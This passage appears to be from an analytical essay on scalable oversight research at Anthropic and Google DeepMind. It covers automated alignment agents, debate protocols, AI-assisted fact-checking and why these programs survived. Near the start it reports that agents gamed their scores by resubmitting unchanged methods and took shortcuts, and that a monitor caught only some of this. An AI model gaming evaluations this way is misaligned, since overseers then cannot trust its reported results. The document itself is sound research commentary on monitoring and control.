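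The best methods closed anywhere from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved results on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so these gains were more robust than those in April.

The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary of the study repeats the caution, but its chart for deception compares the agents' average of 85% with a human average of 20%. The agents' best method for deception was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

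A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues noted that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low count is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect cheating by an agent that was.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model closed 72%. This result comes close to what OpenAI had wanted from its automated alignment researcher. However, Sonnet 5 chose its method using the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours.

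Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they could test whether a method worked. They contrasted these problems with tasks such as scalable oversight itself, where people have to judge the research and might miss an agent's mistakes. The study therefore shows that AI agents can do useful alignment work when the results are easy to measure, but it doesn't settle who will check the agents' work when the results are hard to measure.

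### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can help with that checking. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to identify the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

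The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so even this result could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

People did better, but before the discussions they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Their estimated agreement on the final test was 77%, after Baig and colleagues had kept only pairs with a large difference in score and labels the researchers were very confident in. A model that matched people on these pairs might still be little help with proposals that people disagree about.

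### Whether the program shows that safety has priority

A company can keep a safety team for years without making safety its top priority. Critics can say that Anthropic warns about the dangers of powerful AI while racing to build it. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

The oversight research doesn't refute this charge, and some of it could support it. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments to make a model more honest can probably do the same to make one more capable. The published studies were also cheap by the standards of a leading AI company. The April study cost about as much as a used car, and junior researchers on Anthropic's fellowship program contributed to all three of the 2026 studies. The studies don't show how much computing power Anthropic gives to oversight, or whether an oversight result has ever delayed a product.

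Anthropic had answered this objection in 2023, arguing that many safety methods, including debate and Constitutional AI, work only on large models, and that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. If so, a cautious company that fell far behind could not do the most useful research. Anthropic also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public, a delay that presumably cost it some revenue.

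The argument gives a safety-minded company a good reason to build advanced models, but it would justify almost any pace, since a rival will usually be close behind. In the same 2023 document, Anthropic promised to accept outside limits on that pace by committing publicly not to develop models beyond certain thresholds unless it could meet safety standards. Anthropic therefore weakened its answer to the critics when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

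### What kept the program going

Anthropic does not appear to have ended any oversight project because of a bad result. The clearest case of researchers changing course after a bad result is at New York University, where Bowman's group switched from short written debates to longer ones that included questions.

Some of Anthropic's early ideas have become less prominent, though. In 2023 it thought process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for how it works instead of for its results, might be the most promising path to safe systems at around human level. In 2026 it graded its automated researchers almost entirely on results, and they found shortcuts. Anthropic didn't use debate to check their work either. The last major debate study with Anthropic researchers had gone well, so if the company has lost interest in debate, disappointing results are probably not the reason.

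Good results made it easier for Anthropic to continue its oversight research but were probably not decisive, since most were preliminary and OpenAI closed its Superalignment team despite promising results. Anthropic probably kept Constitutional AI because it was commercially useful, and the human labels it saved would have been reason enough. Commercial usefulness explains less about the sandwiching and debate studies, which had no obvious use in a product at the time.

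Personnel was probably decisive. Amodei and Kaplan both worked on Constitutional AI and the sandwiching study, and as founders they could protect such research in a way Leike could not at OpenAI. The researchers who joined in 2024 strengthened the program and changed its direction, but it would probably have survived without them. The founders' belief that powerful AI might arrive soon was probably decisive too. It was a large part of their reason for starting the company, and it later made automated alignment research seem urgent. OpenAI's leaders held the same belief, so it was not enough on its own to sustain a program.

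## Google DeepMind's oversight research, 2018 to 2026

DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, published its first proposal for scalable oversight in 2018. The work continued after two of its leaders, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, left, and after a 2023 merger with another Google lab created Google DeepMind. It also continued after a large study of debate in 2024 produced mostly disappointing results.

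### From recursive reward modelling to self-critique

Leike's 2018 proposal, recursive reward modelling, starts with a task that people can judge easily. Their judgments train a reward model, which developers use to train an assistant. People then use the assistant to judge a harder task, and those judgments train the next reward model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes each generation of reward models as helping to train more powerful systems. For the bridge report, one assistant might check the sums and another might look for inspection records that contradict the text. With their help, the official could rate whole reports, and developers could use the ratings to train a better report-writer.

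Recursive reward modeling, like factored cognition, works only if judging a hard task breaks down into easier tasks. A mistake in an early assistant can also spread to every later stage. Leike took the idea to OpenAI in early 2021, shortly after Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and brought debate with him.

When DeepMind advertised jobs on Irving's Scalable Alignment team in 2022, including some for cognitive scientists to run experiments on people, it summed up the team's approach as "make AI critique itself". The plan had three parts:

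- Help people supervise, by having models explain their reasoning, cite evidence and argue against themselves when they are wrong.
- Make sure the explanations match the reasoning that actually produced the answer.
- Search deliberately for failures that don't occur in normal use.

The team thought each part would fail without the others. A model that only explains itself could produce a decision first and a made-up justification afterwards. A full record of its reasoning could run to terabytes, too much for anyone to read without help. Debate was an example of the first part, and the team expected its eventual method to differ from pure debate in many ways.

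Around the same time, DeepMind was training a chatbot called Sparrow. Irving told Reed that it mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the researchers then trained it to write poetry too, what it had learned didn't carry over, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Better oversight of the factual answers would not have fixed this, which is why Shah and colleagues warned in 2024 that even perfect amplified oversight may not be enough. A system can still misbehave in situations unlike those in which people supervised it.

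### Irving's move to the UK AI Security Institute

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 for the British government's AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* he recalls thinking the move meant giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, a view he now calls "a bad take". He came to think that company safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers could try strategies outside that range.

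Debate was one of the institute's research subjects, and Irving developed a new debate protocol there with two researchers who were still at DeepMind. The institute's alignment team also ran the £30 million Alignment Project, through which the UK government and its partners offered research grants, cloud computing and venture funding for start-ups.

In 2026 Irving and colleagues from that team helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that seeks mathematical reasons for confidence in alignment before anyone trains superintelligence. For debate, this would mean proving that enough data and training make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. Nobody has such a proof for neural networks, and Resolution aims to prove results only under simplifying assumptions about training. It doesn't consider any single one of its lines of research highly likely to succeed.

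DeepMind continued its debate research after Irving left. Its largest debate study appeared seven months later, in July 2024, and he was not among its eleven authors. OpenAI had not resumed debate research after he left there, but DeepMind evidently had enough other people who wanted to do it.

### Weak models judging strong ones

For that study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's best models, as the debater. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model. Most earlier experiments had used a single reading task in which the judge couldn't see the text. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and two possible answers per question:

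- In three reading tasks, the debaters could see an article and the judge could not. A tool confirmed whether their quotations were genuine.
- In five tasks, everyone had the same information, so the judge's only disadvantage was ability. The questions covered general knowledge, difficult science, logic, maths and common misconceptions.
- One task combined text with images. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

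The researchers compared six protocols. In two, the judge answered alone, with or without the article. The other four were consultancy, a three-round debate, and "open" versions of both, which let the consultant or one of the debaters argue for the answer it considered correct.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues admitted that consultancy was probably easy to beat, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is a poor adviser. The harder test was whether judges were more accurate after debate than when they answered alone.

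| Task | Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | GPT-3.5 and both Geminis | Better |
| Reading | Gemma 7B | No better |
| Same information | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Same information | GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Same information | Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Same information | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |
| Images | Gemini Pro 1.5 | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

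A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate made no difference. With this many comparisons, a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence of a difference. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the tasks with equal information, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters. They concluded that debate had little or no benefit.

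Shah and colleagues, who lead the wider safety team, drew three disappointing conclusions from these experiments. In the reading tasks, judges given the article did much better than judges given a debate, although theory suggests the two should do about equally well. In the tasks with equal information, debate didn't make weak judges more accurate. Finally, stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy only slightly, whereas Khan and colleagues had found a clearer improvement on one reading task.

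The open protocols gave a more encouraging result, because judges caught many more wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, though they accepted somewhat fewer right ones. A rough example shows how this can improve training even if overall accuracy stays the same. In the five tasks with equal information, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed would be right on 84 questions out of 100, but would reward all 16 of the consultant's mistakes. A judge who caught half of those mistakes and wrongly rejected a tenth of the right answers would also be right on about 84 questions, but would reward only eight mistakes, which makes a much better training signal.

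### Whether the judges were to blame

Shah and colleagues read some of the debates and thought the arguments were quite good, but suspected that the models weren't good at judging them. Kenton and colleagues suggested that this was because developers train and test models mainly on direct questions, so the models have had much less practice at judging debates.

The explanation is plausible, but it also gives supporters of debate a way to discount an unwelcome result. The researchers had already tried to help the judges. Showing them worked examples made no significant difference, and asking them to reason before answering either made no significant difference or made them worse. Neither method is as powerful as training, so this doesn't refute the explanation, though a clear improvement would have supported it. Khan and colleagues' human judges were more accurate than their model judges,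 but this was also true without a debate, and debate raised both groups' accuracy by 28 percentage points. Stronger support came later from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The team planned to train model judges to behave more like human judges, then train the debaters through debate and check whether the gaps closed. Training the debaters matters because Kenton and colleagues had only prompted their models to debate. Debate is meant to be a training method, and its theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have learned to win.

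An outsider could test the explanation without access to Gemini's training. The first step is to collect a fixed set of debates between open models, on questions where the judge has the same information as the debaters. The outsider would then show identical transcripts to an untrained model, to a model trained to judge debates, and to people. Each would also answer similar questions without a debate, because training may simply make a model better at the subject. Let $D$ be a judge's accuracy after debates and $Q$ its accuracy alone, before training (0) and after it (1). The improvement specific to judging debates is

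$$G = (D_1 - D_0) - (Q_1 - Q_0)$$

If training raises accuracy after debates from 70% to 80%, but also raises accuracy without them from 72% to 79%, then $G$ is only three points. A large $G$ on unfamiliar subjects would support the team's explanation. If $G$ stayed near zero, and people gained nothing from the transcripts either, the problem would probably be the debaters or the protocol. It would also help if experts checked whether the honest debater ever pointed out the decisive mistake, because if it didn't, the judge isn't to blame for missing that argument.

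### Two answers to obfuscated arguments

DeepMind's theorists worked on obfuscated arguments, the problem that had ended OpenAI's human debates. Their first answer was doubly-efficient debate, which guarantees that an honest debater can win with a practical amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

The drawback is that debaters must write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes software, which would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate then loses the short exchange that made it attractive. Shah and colleagues wanted the honest side's work to depend on the length of an argument that an AI system could judge,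 which may be far shorter than one a person could follow.

Prover-estimator debate makes the exchange short again by changing which debater has to find the mistake. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

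Barnes and Christiano's recipe for an obfuscated argument shows why this helps. Alice defends a false claim, F, by arguing that a statement, A, is true and that A implies F. Neither debater knows which step is false. Bob can now rate both steps at 50% instead of guessing. Alice's argument needs both steps, so these ratings leave F unsupported, and she must say which one is wrong. She can't do this reliably, because she doesn't know whether A is true either.

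Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot fault on average, using not much more computation than she does. They construct Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This works only once her strategy is fixed, so the theorem assumes she commits first.

The protocol makes an honest Alice's task harder because Bob can also cast doubt on true claims. Suppose her argument depends on all 100 of its steps. If Bob rates each step 99% likely to be true and treats the doubts as independent, her conclusion is only 37% likely by his estimate. She can object that 99% is too low for a particular step, but correcting one step barely changes the total. The same doubts would hardly weaken an argument that needs only 90 of 100 software tests to pass.

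Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If she can't, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. They argue that this is safer than accepting a false claim, and that people should distrust conclusions that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments. But some important truths may have no stable argument that a debater can find, and nobody knows how common such truths are.

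An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and joined as co-authors. The earlier definition used probabilities conditional on other claims, while the July 2026 version limits changes in each claim's overall probability.

Both protocols bear little resemblance to the debates that models can hold today. Irving told Reed that models' adversarial exchanges break down after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds helped judges no more than one. The theory depends on following a long argument down to a single step, so experiments with short debates can't test its main claim.

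### Helping people check facts

The team also studied a simpler kind of oversight, in which an AI system helps a person check whether a sentence is true. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, DeepMind cognitive scientist Sophie Bridgers described the design as a kind of sandwich. The assistant was better at fact-checking than the human raters but worse than expert fact-checkers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

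People still did better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the assistant raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on the same set of sentences, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

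They then tested nine ways of showing the assistant's work to people who were rating the hard sentences. Some of the results were:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

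People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts trusted them too much. They did very well when the assistant was right, but it misled them when it was wrong, and overall they were not significantly more accurate than people without help. Quotations alone were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The one-round debate in the last row of the table didn't mislead raters, but it didn't help them either, perhaps because they ignored it.

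Combining the assistant with people who saw quotations raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, the study's best result. Some of this improvement probably came from practice, because many of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, individual raters without help were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the assistant's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore have to change as they improve.

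Later studies on other tasks found less benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgments added only 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of AI alone. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected more than 35,000 judgments on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. People and AI were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78% of questions, compared with 65.3% for AI alone. None of the tested methods for choosing between them came close to 78% on average.

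Shi and colleagues also found signs of overtrust. On questions the AI got wrong, unaided groups of raters were right about 36% of the time, and groups with AI help about 21%. The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop, but DeepMind's controlled experiments had shown the same pattern. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, led this one after moving to Sampura Research, so he evidently still thought the approach worth pursuing.

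### Sparse autoencoders and debate

In 2024 Shah and colleagues described their team's three "big bets" as amplified oversight, interpretability and assessing dangerous capabilities. The interpretability work relied heavily on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent another model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will stand for a recognisable concept, such as sarcasm or Python code. The team had designed two new kinds of sparse autoencoder and released a large collection of them for other researchers.

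Two years later, the team had largely changed its mind about sparse autoencoders. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the team tried them on a variety of practical tasks, got "primarily negative results" and moved most of its interpretability effort to other topics. It later released another collection of them, so it did not abandon the method completely. Debate had also given disappointing results in 2024, but by 2026 the oversight team was putting most of its effort into experiments on various kinds of debate.

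One reason for the difference is that the disappointing results were stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against debate. The interpretability researchers had tried sparse autoencoders on the kind of task they were meant for. The oversight researchers had not yet tested debate as a training method, and they had a specific reason to think that untrained judges were weakening its results.

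Interpretability researchers also had more alternatives than oversight researchers. They could switch to probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, and the team has since helped put probes into Google's defences against misuse. One option for oversight researchers is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Shah and Farquhar describe as an alternative to strengthening the overseer. It trains a model on each step separately, and the overseer rewards steps that look likely to be useful later. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a trick whose reward would come only several steps later, even if the overseer would have missed the trick. But the model can learn only those long-term plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

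The two teams also seem to have judged their work by different standards. The interpretability team adopted what Shah and Farquhar call a pragmatic approach, which measures progress on practical tasks. By that standard, debate would have looked poor in 2024, because it gave weak judges little or no help on tasks where they had the same information as the debaters. The oversight team instead judges debate by what it might do for systems that people can no longer supervise. Shah told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the difficulty of supervising such systems was one of the things that first worried him about AI, and that today's systems don't yet pose it.

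This is a reasonable basis for patience, since a method for supervising superhuman AI may not help much while people can still judge most answers themselves. But someone could have defended sparse autoencoders the same way, by arguing that more capable models would need them more. The team could better justify treating debate differently by saying what result would lead it to stop working on it.

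Most of the evidence that could settle the question is unpublished. Shah and Farquhar write that the team has not yet released its recent debate experiments, which may include the tests of trained judges it planned in 2024. Either training closed the gaps and the evidence for debate is now much stronger, or the team is holding debate to a lower standard. Without those results, it seems more likely that the team continued in 2024 because of the evidence, and that a more patient standard has probably become more important since.

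### Production work and the "midgame"

According to the July 2026 account, the safety team is now "fully in the midgame" and focuses more on getting its work into Google's products. The team used to avoid the immediate problems of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because working on them took a lot of effort and the problems seemed unlike future risks. Part of the team, called Deep Alignment, now works closely with the Gemini developers.

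Shah and Farquhar give several reasons for the change. Current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for methods to carry over, and early choices may be hard to reverse. They also want to be ready in case timelines are short and a Gemini model soon starts driving AI research itself, a precaution that doesn't require believing short timelines are likely.

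In the December 2025 interview, Shah said that the team had plenty of ideas and that implementing them was now harder than finding them. According to a summary by the host, Wiblin, this increased the team's need for software engineers relative to machine learning researchers. A single Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to languages, and a change that improves safety can damage something else. Shah said that the company could therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to change than the model itself. Debate would be among the harder methods to introduce because it would alter how Google trains the model.

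The team has recently put more of its effort into debate experiments, so production work has not displaced debate. Amplified oversight may still have lost standing within the wider team. It was one of three big bets in 2024, while the 2026 account covers it as one of seven research areas, after monitoring, Deep Alignment and interpretability. The order of topics in a blog post is weak evidence of how a company spends its money, and neither account gives a budget for oversight.

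Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the team hasn't made automated alignment research a priority. Shah expects it to resemble ordinary AI research so closely that a system able to speed up one could speed up the other, provided the company gives it enough computing power. He therefore sees little need to prepare now. If he is wrong about the resemblance, preparation may come too late, but his view leaves the oversight team freer to work on debate.

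### Why the program survived

DeepMind's safety team was expanding and had support from senior managers. It grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, when it had roughly 30 to 50 people, depending on whom one counts. Its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had co-written the 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling. Anca Dragan, who ran the wider safety organisation, later co-led Gemini's post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour.

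OpenAI's Superalignment team had similar advantages, with about 25 researchers at the end and a company co-founder, Sutskever, among its leaders. But Sutskever lost his influence in the board crisis, and Legg's team went through no comparable disruption. Oversight at DeepMind was also part of a larger safety group, so it could lose its best-known researcher and still keep its managers and its place in the company.

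Google's wealth probably helped too. Shah pointed out that DeepMind had a safety team well before he joined and was voluntarily spending money on it. He took this as a sign that the company cares about safety, but it is also a sign that the company could afford the team. A wealthy parent company can fund years of research that yields no product, but it can also close a small team even when the savings are negligible.

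Shah's team can only advise. If it considers a model unsafe, he can take the matter to Dragan, who can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule them. Shah also described Google as very cautious about making public commitments. The oversight program has therefore avoided a broken promise like OpenAI's over 20% of its compute, but outsiders have no commitment to hold Google to if the program shrinks. Most of what outsiders know comes from the team's leaders, who have an interest in presenting the program well. Their admissions about debate and sparse autoencoders are more credible because they go against that interest.

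Personnel was probably the decisive factor in the program's survival. The leaders who remained after Irving left believed in debate and had the standing to continue it. Experimental results changed the team's methods, and less patient leaders would probably have ended the debate work in response. Commercial priorities were not decisive, though Google's money allowed the leaders to be patient, and work on Gemini drew other safety researchers towards production. Shorter timelines also encouraged that shift but had little visible effect on the debate research.
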